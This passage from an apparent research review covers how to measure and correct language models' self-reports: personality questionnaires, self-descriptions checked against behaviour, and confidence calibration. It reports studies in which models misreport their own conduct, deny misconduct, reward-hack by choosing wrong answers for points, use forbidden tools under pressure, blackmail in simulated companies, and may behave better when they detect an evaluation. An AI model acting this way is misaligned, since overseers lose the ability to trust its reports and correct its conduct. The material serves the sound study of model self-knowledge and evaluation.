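More pairs would help, but perhaps not much. Suppose forced-choice recovery is 0.60. If noise were the only problem, doubling the number of pairs would raise recovery to about 0.73. With a ceiling of 0.74, it would rise to only about 0.66.

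Pairing a desirable statement with an undesirable one would restore the missing information, but it would also make the best answer obvious again. Designers of questionnaires for people face the same choice, and *Mix-keying or desirability-matching in the construction of forced-choice measures* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers practical recommendations on it.

### Forced choice without an assigned profile

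An earlier comparison shows how hard it is to judge a format when the right answer is unknown. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how similar 120 statements were to their nature as an AI. The models rated the statements one at a time and also ranked them in blocks of three. Statements in a block could differ in desirability by up to two points on a ten-point scale, a much looser match than Okada and colleagues achieved.

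Li and colleagues scored each trait by adding up points from the rankings. A forward-keyed statement counted as +1 if the model ranked it first, 0 if second and −1 if third, and they reversed the signs for reverse-keyed statements. They concluded that forced choice showed differences between models and between traits more clearly. It also gave much lower scores for extraversion, which they considered more accurate because a model has no real need for parties or friends.

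A simpler explanation is the scoring. If the three statements in a block are all flattering or all unflattering, the block's points add up to zero once neuroticism is reversed. Most blocks should be close to this, because in this questionnaire a statement's desirability mostly goes with its keying. The five trait totals must then also add up to roughly zero. The models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, so their combined score for extraversion and openness had to be low. A model that was moderately extraverted but even more conscientious, agreeable and calm would get much the same result.

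Li and colleagues also found forced choice more consistent for five of the six models. GPT-4o, for example, had a consistency index of 0.92 with forced choice and 0.73 with ratings. But they calculated the two indices differently. The rating index depends on the gap between forward-keyed and flipped reverse-keyed answers, so acquiescence and nay-saying lower it. GPT-4o's rating index of 0.73 corresponds to an average gap of about 1.9 points on the seven-point scale, and Llama 3.1 8B's index of 0.33 corresponds to a gap of about 4.7 points.

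The forced-choice index measures how often a model ranks two statements in the same order when the researchers rearrange the block. It cannot fall below 0.5, and random rankings would score about 0.66 on average. GLM-4-9B had the highest rating index of the six models and the lowest forced-choice index, so the two indices evidently measure different things.

The experiment varied temperature only in the forced-choice version, so it does not support the further conclusion that temperature affects forced choice less than it affects ratings. The models also had no assigned profile, so even a fair comparison of the two formats' consistency would not have shown which was more accurate.

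### Playing a character and describing oneself

The persona experiment tests accuracy, but only in describing a character who is faking or being honest on instruction. Getting from there to correcting a model's description of itself takes two more steps, and both are uncertain.

Results on instructed faking may not extend to spontaneous distortion. Okada and colleagues measure the change in score between the honest and faking instructions, so subtracting the scores removes any bias present under both. Suppose a model makes every persona look 0.8 points calmer than its assigned profile, even when the prompt asks for honesty. This bias wouldn't affect the measured shift, or the recovery correlation, since the personas stay in the same order, so the model could score perfectly on both measures and still be substantially biased.

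This is a practical concern, because Okada and colleagues cite evidence that models give more flattering answers when they detect an evaluation, even without being told to. Matched pairs would also reduce that bias if it affected both statements equally, but it may not when a model answers as itself. For example, one of the 30 pairs consists of "Don't put my mind on the task at hand" and "Often feel blue", which are almost equally undesirable in a human adult (1.65 and 1.63). If post-training discourages a model from claiming distress, it has another reason to reject the second statement. It would then choose the first more often, and would look calmer and less conscientious than it is. Researchers who want to use forced choice for models' self-reports should therefore match statements on how desirable they are for an AI system, and check the match separately for statements about feelings.

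The second step is to generalize from a character's traits to the model's own. When a prompt describes someone as extremely anxious and the model then agrees that this person worries about things, it has understood and followed the description. A model with no knowledge of its own tendencies could do this. An error in playing the character also doesn't show that the model would describe itself inaccurately.

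Okada and colleagues interpret questionnaire scores as tendencies to respond in certain ways to standardized prompts, not as evidence of human-like inner dispositions. They also accept that synthetic personas may lack the richness of real personalities and that other questionnaires may give different results. On this reading, assigning a profile tests the questionnaire and its scoring. This is useful to do first, because a questionnaire that can't recover a profile stated in the prompt is unlikely to recover one that depends on the model's self-knowledge.

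## Self-descriptions compared with measured behaviour

A model that can play an assigned character may still describe its own conduct inaccurately, so researchers also check self-reports against measured behaviour, such as how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong.

Some studies compare different models to test whether those that describe themselves as more cautious also behave more cautiously. Others compare one model's behaviour across situations to test whether its self-reports predict where it is likely to misbehave. A model's self-reports could be right about its overall level of caution but wrong about where that caution fails, so success on one comparison doesn't guarantee success on the other.

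### Differences between models

Most earlier comparisons used human personality questionnaires. Their scores may have failed to match behaviour because traits such as extraversion describe chatbots poorly. To rule this out, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

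Contreras formed five scales by grouping items that rose and fell together across models. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user, deference covers staying within the request and withholding judgement, and guardedness covers caution and refusals. Boldness covers being original and opinionated, and verbosity covers preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers from the same models to 20 everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these answers on the same five qualities, and three language model judges rated all 2,500.

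| Scale | Reliability of self-report (alpha) | Correlation with human ratings | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.97 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.94 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The models described themselves very consistently, but their self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain such a low correlation. The ratings' reliability was between 0.31 and 0.62, so a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at between 0.55 and 0.78. On four of the five scales, the correlation was so close to zero that Spearman's correction for unreliability barely changed it.

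The failure of self-descriptions on guardedness is the most informative, because people rated that quality most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average.

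Acquiescence is unlikely to be the cause. About half of the original rating-scale items were reverse-keyed, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers on the final scales differed by at most 0.22 points on a five-point scale. However, the boldness and verbosity scales kept few reverse-keyed items, so they are the least protected against acquiescence, and verbosity was the only scale that seemed to work. Its correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

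The result also depended on who did the rating. Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who had used only the model judges would have concluded that the scale was fairly accurate. The difference rests on a single statistical test (*p* = 0.04), but it is a reason not to check a model's self-reports only against another model's ratings.

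With 25 models and 20 prompts, Contreras can rule out a strong average relationship between self-descriptions and behaviour, but not a modest one on a particular scale. The questionnaire format may also be part of the problem. Contreras wrote some items as short scenarios with four possible responses. These covered the same tendencies as the rating scales but ranked the models in an unrelated order (an average correlation of −0.07).

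### Models auditing their own output

A model might be better at finding faults in text it has just written than at summarizing its general conduct. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested this in *The Personalization Mirage* by giving each of 12 models three facts about a fictional user and asking it to write, for example, the user's dating profile or a description of their apartment. The model then labelled each claim about the user in its response according to whether the three facts supported it.

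A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled the same responses. It marked between 35% and 49% of each model's claims as unsupported. The researchers checked 400 of its labels against a human annotator's, and the two sets agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was unsupported.

The self-audited rates ranged much more widely, from 13% to 58%. Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-audited rate but the highest judged rate (49%), while Kimi K2.5 had the highest self-audited rate and a middling judged rate (43%). Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60. With so few models, the interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the relationship may not be negative. Still, there is no sign that the self-audits could help someone choose the more careful model.

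Sun and colleagues suggest that the models differ in how strictly they label, with some calling almost any inference reasonable and others flagging almost any inference as a problem. If so, the distortion is close to a response style, because it depends more on how a model uses the labels than on what it wrote. It also differs from social desirability, since the models did not understate their errors much on average (the mean self-audited rate was 40.1%, and the mean judged rate was 41.6%). Adding the same amount to every model's figure would therefore help little. Giving all the models the same claims to label would measure each one's strictness directly, much as anchoring vignettes do for rating scales.

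Strictness matters less when comparing responses from the same model, because it affects all of that model's labels. Sun and colleagues split each model's 900 responses at the median number of unsupported claims. They then calculated how often a response from the worse half had a higher self-audited rate than one from the better half. Guessing would give 0.50. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, and nine of the 12 scored above 0.75. A developer could therefore reasonably use a model's self-audit to decide which of its outputs to check first.

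A model could rank its responses by their share of unsupported claims fairly well without any self-knowledge, just by recognizing which tasks require more guesswork. For example, describing someone's apartment from three facts about their hobbies takes more guesswork than choosing them a birthday present, and the share of unsupported claims was 58% for apartments and 27% for presents. The same approach would work equally well for ranking any other model's responses. To find out whether a model knows something specific to itself, researchers need to compare its answers with what anyone could have guessed.

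### A test with nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the fullest direct comparison so far of models' self-descriptions with their measured behaviour. They used nine published or adapted evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, factual knowledge, demographic bias, lying under pressure, breaches of an airline's customer-service policy, handing customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail in simulated companies. In the reward-hacking evaluation, a model can earn more exam points by choosing an answer it believes is wrong. In PropensityBench, an agent comes under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool when a safe one would also work.

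The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each one. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the conditions are academic subjects such as law and physics, and the behaviour is abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. They then described each condition to the model and asked in how many out of 100 such situations it would show the behaviour.

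Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models. Six were small or medium-sized, and the other three (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were each tested twice, with reasoning on and off, making twelve entries in total. For each entry and evaluation, they calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, scoring it as zero if the model gave the same prediction for every condition. They chose the wording of each question using one set of conditions, wrote down what they expected, and then tested the wording once on held-out conditions.

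A low correlation can reflect noise in the measured rates rather than poor prediction, so they also calculated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would achieve given that noise. The ceiling is the square root of the rates' reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80, and a correlation of 0.40 is half of what was possible. They excluded 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the reliability was below 0.5 or the behaviour never varied. GPT-5.5, for instance, never used the forbidden tool in the held-back PropensityBench conditions, so there were no riskier and safer conditions to tell apart.

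The most important control was a second version of the question, about how often capable AI agents in general would do the same thing. If a model has self-knowledge, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general do. Without this control, a model would appear to have self-knowledge even if its answers reflected only the general tendency of assistants to give way on difficult subjects.

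### How much the corrections recovered

The table shows the results for the held-back conditions. The average error is the predicted rate minus the measured rate, so −0.19 means predictions were 19 percentage points too low on average.

| What the prediction is based on | Correlation with behaviour | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself | +0.04 | −0.19 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general | +0.16 | −0.07 |
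| Model's choice between two situations | +0.22 | (no scale) |
| Answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| Answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | +0.53 | −0.01 |

Models' answers to the direct question gave the researchers almost no information about where a model would misbehave. The answers were quite repeatable, with a split-half reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, so collecting more of them would not have helped. Asking for honesty would not have helped either, since one of the wordings available to the researchers already asked the model to report how it would actually act, not what it thought they wanted to hear.

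*Paired comparison.* Forced choice did better than direct questions. The model read descriptions of two situations and chose the one in which it was more likely to take the action. The advantage was clear on PropensityBench, where every model answered the direct question with the same denial for every condition. Even a model that answers 0% every time has to pick one of the two situations, and these choices correlated with behaviour at +0.21. However, the format only ranks the situations and doesn't measure how risky each one is.

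Asking about AI agents in general also helped, but the gain depended on the wording. The original question asked about AI agents, but the description of the situation still addressed the model as "you". When Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the description in the third person, the correlation for the question about agents in general fell from 0.19 to 0.06, about the same as for the question about the model itself (0.07). These figures come from the six smaller models and the conditions used for development.

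The list experiment let the models hide an admission in a count. Across six models and four evaluations, the resulting estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour, with an interval from −0.09 to +0.10. The experiment used about half of all the questions in the study, so a small sample does not explain the result.

With randomised response, in which chance partly decides the answer, one model's responses on the sycophancy evaluation correlated +0.47 with its behaviour. The correlation came from differences between conditions in how often the model hedged by choosing the answer that revealed nothing, rather than from honest admissions. The hedging was useful only after the researchers had worked out, from other conditions, whether more of it meant more or less sycophancy.

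*Changes of register.* Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the direct question in bureaucratic, plain, informal and slang versions. On PropensityBench, slang combined with a remark that models do this all the time led Llama 4 Maverick to report a nonzero rate in 9 of 23 conditions, and its answers then had a correlation of +0.47 with its behaviour. The same wording produced flat denials or noise from the other models. In general, when the researchers pushed models to give more nonzero answers, the correlation tended to fall, because the extra nonzero answers did not match where the behaviour occurred.

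On the sycophancy evaluation, some models rated themselves firmest on the subjects where they gave way most. Self-ratings that are reliably backwards are still useful, because a researcher can reverse them, just as a scorer flips a reverse-keyed item. Blandfort and Pawar used some of the conditions to learn whether each model's predictions ran the right way, reversed them if necessary, and then scored them on the remaining conditions.

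This procedure raised the correlation on sycophancy from 0.23 to 0.35 for paired comparisons in which the model saw the exact test questions, and from 0.13 to 0.18 for the generic-agent question. The correlation for direct self-reports on the same evaluation barely changed (−0.02 before and −0.03 after). Averaged over all the evaluations, the procedure slightly lowered the correlation for nearly every method, because most answers already had the right sign and it sometimes learned the wrong one from a small sample. It also needs measured behaviour from the same model on similar conditions, so it can't be used on a model nobody has tested.

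Clarifying the question sometimes made the answers worse. In one version, the researchers told the model exactly how the evaluation worked and what counted as taking the action, without showing it any test questions. On reward hacking, one Gemini model's average predicted rate fell from 75% to 0% once the description identified the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer for points, and one DeepSeek model's fell from 44% to 8%. On PropensityBench, five of the six models still answered exactly 0 for every condition. The description helped only on the evaluation of factual knowledge, where the models had nothing discreditable to deny. This is a problem for questionnaire designers, who usually fix a vague question by making it more specific.

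### The level of an answer and the information in it

The average error was worst on PropensityBench, at −0.42. The models answered 0% throughout but used the forbidden tool about 42% of the time on average.

Suppose a model uses the tool in 10%, 30%, 50% and 80% of trials in four situations, an average of 42.5%, but reports 0% for all four. Adding 42.5 points to each answer removes the average bias and cuts the root-mean-square error from 50 points to 26. But the corrected answers are all 42.5%, so they can't show where the model misbehaves most. The researcher got the 42.5 by measuring the model's behaviour, so they could have produced the same corrected answers without asking the model anything.

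Correcting for models' tendency to describe themselves too favourably fixes the overall level of their answers. This is worth doing when the answers also rank situations or models correctly, but it can't add self-knowledge that the answers don't contain.

Even the overall level of the self-reports is harder to correct than it appears from the averages. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, answers to the direct question, about the model itself, were 15 points lower than answers to the generic question, about AI agents in general. Switching to the generic question shrinks the average error over all nine evaluations from −19 to −7 points, but some of that improvement comes from errors in opposite directions cancelling out. On PropensityBench, the generic answers were still 35 points too low. On reward hacking, they were 31 points too high, while the direct answers were only 2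 points too low. Ignoring direction, the average error was 25 points for the direct question and 27 points for the generic one.

The generic question is thus a reasonable way to avoid systematically favourable answers across a broad set of behaviours, but researchers cannot expect it to make the answer about one particular behaviour more accurate.

### Did the answers contain any self-knowledge?

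Models may behave so similarly that there is little for any of them to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know from the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with the other models' average / noise ceiling)²

If the correlation is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.90, the share is 1 − 0.44, or 56%. The estimate was about 4% for factual knowledge, because the models mostly scored lower on the same subjects. It was about 97% for the evaluation of airline policy breaches, so a model with self-knowledge would have had much to report there. The exact figures depend on which other models are in the study.

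The researchers then took the answers each model gave about itself after seeing the exact test questions, and compared them with its own behaviour and that of other models. The answers matched other models' behaviour almost as well as the model's own, with average correlations of 0.25 and 0.27 respectively.

The average of the other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24). Averaging cancels some of the models' individual mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison of 0.27 with 0.25 doesn't have this problem.

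Models didn't show any special access to their own behaviour when given their own records either. When a model saw its measured rates for some conditions and predicted the rest, its predictions had a correlation of +0.19 with the measured rates. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 with the same records. When each of the six smaller models read every model's records, they predicted no better from their own than from the others'.

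After the researchers adjusted for the average behaviour of the other models, answers that models gave while seeing the test questions still correlated weakly with behaviour (0.12), mostly because of the evaluations of sycophancy and demographic bias. This could reflect slight self-knowledge, or the models may have read the questions in a way that happened to help. For the direct question, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

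More capable models weren't clearly better at describing their own behaviour. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the three larger models than for the smaller ones. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

If a model doesn't know how it behaves, training might teach it, as Perez and Long proposed for questions about moral status. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own acquiescence, measured as how much more often the model endorses something when endorsing it means answering "yes" rather than "no". All four became better at predicting their own acquiescence on kinds of question they had not trained on.

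But the training also changed the behaviour. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated 0.95 with its acquiescence before training and 0.85 with its acquiescence afterwards, so they partly described its earlier behaviour. The skill also didn't carry over broadly to the other evaluations. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models to predict features of their next response to a single prompt. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 46% to 74% correct, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations hardly changed (from 0.18 to 0.19). This is discouraging for Perez and Long's plan, which needs such training to generalize.

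### Where stated preferences predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a much closer match between what models say and what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they asked five frontier models which entity they preferred in every pair from a set of 72. In separate conversations, they asked the models which entity in each pair a user should donate to. The rankings based on stated preferences and on donation advice correlated between 0.94 and 0.98.

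The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences, and the preference questions were not in their context when they gave the advice.

The connection between the models' self-descriptions and their behaviour weakened as the behaviour became less like the question they had been asked. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two of the five models did slightly better when the money went to an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no effect. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect in any model, but they ran too few trials to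 detect a small one.

Their results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's. Choosing a preferred entity and choosing one to recommend are nearly the same task, so the same associations from training could produce both answers without any self-knowledge. Slama and colleagues did not test whether one model's preferences would predict another model's advice equally well. Asking a model for its preferences is still a very good way to find out which entities it will recommend, but this is not evidence that the model could predict how often it would break a rule under pressure.

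In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a broad Big Five questionnaire and also asked about specific intentions, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers about specific intentions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to the figure for people. The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. For sycophancy, the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour disappeared when the task was in a separate conversation. The model's earlier answer had probably influenced its behaviour, which would mean that asking the question helped to make the answer accurate.

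The answer options can matter as much as the topic. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then decide what to do in 3,000 written dilemmas where such values conflicted. The researchers ranked 16 values by each method and correlated the two rankings.

The correlations varied widely between models when both kinds of question offered only two options. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and built the ranking from the remaining answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed the same two answers in the dilemmas, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices were left to build a ranking from.

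This complicates the case for forced choice. Blandfort and Pawar's paired comparisons recovered some information that a blanket denial had hidden, but when a model has no definite preference, forcing it to choose produces mostly noise. The neutral options let Mahajan and colleagues leave out these weak preferences, which made the stated ranking more predictive without correcting any of the remaining answers. Because the dilemmas are written scenarios, their study compares two sets of answers rather than answers with actions.

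Mahajan and colleagues tried to bring models' behaviour into line with their stated values by putting each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. A few models then acted more consistently with their rankings, but many acted less consistently, including all those in the Claude family.

A model's preferences can be consistent without matching its behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and what the models did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their final moves in economic games. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the model itself ended up with.

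### Ignorance or concealment

A model's answer about its own behaviour might be useless because the model has no accurate information about that behaviour, or because the answer doesn't reflect the information it has. A better method of asking can help only in the second case.

Several of Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models are ignorant of their own behaviour rather than hiding it. The list experiment made admissions safe but uncovered none. Models did poorly even on evaluations where they had nothing to hide, and any graded answers they gave described AI assistants in general. The denials on PropensityBench also don't look like a model protecting only itself, because when the researchers asked each of the six smaller models about all six by name, every model gave the same denial for all of them.

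Other results suggest that models are holding information back. Models that flatly denied misusing tools still gave informative answers about AI agents in general, with a correlation of +0.26 on PropensityBench. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer a question about its record on PropensityBench with reasoning switched off, but answered it with reasoning switched on. Blandfort and Pawar interpret this as the models suppressing general knowledge about AI systems, not private knowledge about themselves.

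The failure of the list experiment is also weaker evidence of ignorance in a model than it would be in people. If post-training has simply taught a model to deny misconduct, it may have no fear of exposure to remove, and it will keep denying misconduct whether or not anyone can see its individual answers. Blandfort and Pawar accept that their experiments cannot fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

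They also list as limits that all nine evaluations are public and that the models used little or no reasoning. A single percentage may also leave out conditions that a model could have stated, such as that it would break the rule only if the user insisted.

Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether a model had recognized an evaluation and behaved better because of it. If the larger models did, their near-perfect behaviour on some of the agentic tests may not reflect what they do in ordinary use. A self-report that disagreed with the test results would then count as an error, even if it accurately described the model's behaviour outside the test.

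## Claims of knowledge and confidence checked against answer keys

When a model answers a chemistry question and reports 90% confidence, a researcher can look up the right answer. Questions with known answers are easy to find, so the researcher can repeat the check thousands of times. This makes "I know this" and "I am 90% sure" the easiest self-reports to check, and probably the easiest to correct.

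### Sensitivity and threshold

A respondent who claims to know a lot may know a lot, or may just be quick to claim knowledge. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone, separates these explanations with two measures. Sensitivity is how well a respondent tells what it knows from what it doesn't, and the threshold is how sure it must be before claiming to know something.

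To measure both, a researcher can ask about 100 real technical terms and 100 invented ones. Claiming to know a real term is a hit, and claiming to know an invented one is a false alarm. The standard formulas are

sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A positive *c* means that the respondent is reluctant to claim knowledge.

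| Respondent | Hits out of 100 | False alarms out of 100 | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| B | 98 | 50 | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| C | 50 | 2 | 2.05 | +1.03 |
| D | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

B claims to know almost three times as many terms as C, but the two have the same sensitivity and differ only in threshold. A and D both claim exactly 100 terms, but A is much better at distinguishing real terms from invented ones. The arithmetic is the same as for balanced keying, with invented terms in place of reverse-keyed items.

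The result depends on the assumed model of guessing. A, B and C are equal under one model, but an older correction gives them very different scores. It assumes that respondents recognize some real terms with certainty and guess at all the others, and it estimates the share known as (hit rate − false-alarm rate)/(1 − false-alarm rate). This gives 81% for A, 96% for B and 49% for C.

Graded confidence can help decide between them, because each cut-off gives another pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, computed these pairs for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. After conversion to *z* values, the pairs fell almost exactly on straight lines, as signal detection theory predicts. The simple formula for *d*′ assumes a slope of 1, but the slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, so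 the formula is only an approximation for these models.

### The overclaiming technique

Delroy Paulhus and colleagues turned this idea into a questionnaire in 2003. People rate how familiar they are with names, events and ideas from fields such as history and science, and about one item in five does not exist. Their ratings are scored for accuracy and bias, which correspond to sensitivity and threshold. Unlike a social desirability scale, the questionnaire can distinguish people who know a lot from people who exaggerate, because the real items measure how much they know.

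In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave the questionnaire to GPT-3.5 to measure its tendency to make things up. The model got a perfect score twice, and Speed dropped the test. Neither *z* value is finite when the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero, so a perfect score shows only that the invented items were too easy. GPT-3.5 could recognize the fakes on a published list and still invent facts elsewhere.

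No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use the full technique to correct a model's claims of knowledge, but *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) comes close. Jung and Gonen created 62,411 plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They tested 23 models on all or part of the set and counted how often a model gave information about something that didn't exist.

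Six widely used open-weight models gave false alarms 16% of the time when asked whether something existed, but 33% of the time when asked what it meant. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rates on invented technical terms were 6% and 42%. A model that rarely gives false alarms when asked whether terms exist may therefore still fail to admit ignorance when a user assumes a term is real.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest false-alarm rates of the six models, at 7% and 9%. But Jung and Gonen found that the models that declined most often on invented terms also tended to decline more on common real ones. The low rates are therefore partly due to a stricter threshold, as with C in the table, and ranking the models by false alarms alone would overstate their self-knowledge.

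The results also depend on which real terms the test includes. Models that declined more often on invented terms also tended to decline more often on rare real terms, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation for common real terms was only 0.31. A test that mixes invented terms with famous ones will probably overstate how well a model can tell what it knows in an obscure field.

### Asking a model what it can answer

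A model can do well on *PhantomBench* just by noticing that a term looks odd. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested whether models know anything about their own abilities in particular. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared the replies with the models' actual results.

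On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard. They differed mainly in their threshold, or how hard a question had to be before they replied "no". Moran and Whiting looked at questions where one model replied "yes" and another "no", and found that the model that replied "yes" was barely more likely to do better. This advantage disappeared after Moran and Whiting adjusted for the models' overall accuracy.

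Mathematics appeared to be an exception only because reasoning models had tried to solve the problems before replying. Trying a problem is a sensible way to find out whether one can solve it, but the resulting reply isn't evidence of prior self-knowledge. Yes-or-no replies are also coarse, so the method could miss a weak signal. Still, the result matches Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' predictions of their own conduct described other models about equally well.

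### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which is sensitivity applied to the model's own answers.

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for confidence assigned at random and 1 for perfect discrimination.

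Cacioli compares two models. The first is 90% accurate and always states 90% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. The second is 80% accurate and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.16, but its AUROC is 1. Its confidence is far more useful because it fully separates right answers from wrong ones, and its calibration is easy to fix.

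*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found large gaps between confidence and accuracy in recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave 95% confidence for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a calibration error of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.08 and 0.88 for GPT-5.2.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Subtracting the same number of points from every confidence rating would therefore make some of them less accurate.

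Models also differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored each model by the average squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome (the Brier score, where lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a respondent would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%.

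### How recalibration works

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy that past answers at that level turned out to have. Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions with known answers and records how sure it is of each one:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Logistic correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 39% |
| 80% | 300 | 150 | 50% | 52% |
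| 90% | 400 | 260 | 65% | 63% |
| 99% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 86% |

The calibration error is 0.244. The next step is to fit a rule that converts stated confidence to corrected confidence without reversing the order of any two answers.

Isotonic regression replaces each stated confidence with the observed accuracy, merging neighbouring groups when their accuracies are out of order. Here the accuracies are already in order, so "90%" becomes 65%. If the "80%" answers had been right 70% of the time, the method would have pooled them with the "90%" answers and given both groups 67%.

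Platt scaling instead fits a smooth logistic curve:

corrected = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* × logit(stated) + *b*)))

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The best fit to the table has *a* = 0.545 and *b* = −0.657, which turns "90%" into 63%. The curve needs fewer answers than isotonic regression and also covers levels that never came up, such as 85%, but it fits each group less exactly.

Finally, the researcher applies the rule to new questions. Someone who wants to act only on answers with at least an 80% chance of being right would have accepted 800 of the original 1,000 based on the model's stated confidence. After correction, only the 100 answers with a stated confidence of 99% qualify.

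A simpler method, temperature scaling, leaves out *b* and divides the logit by a single number. It can't move an answer from above 50% to below it, such as from the "60%" in the table to 40%. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) shows how much this matters for weak models. Gemma 3 1B got only 25.5% of a set of science questions right, with a calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.262, and Platt scaling to 0.030.

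### Results on language models

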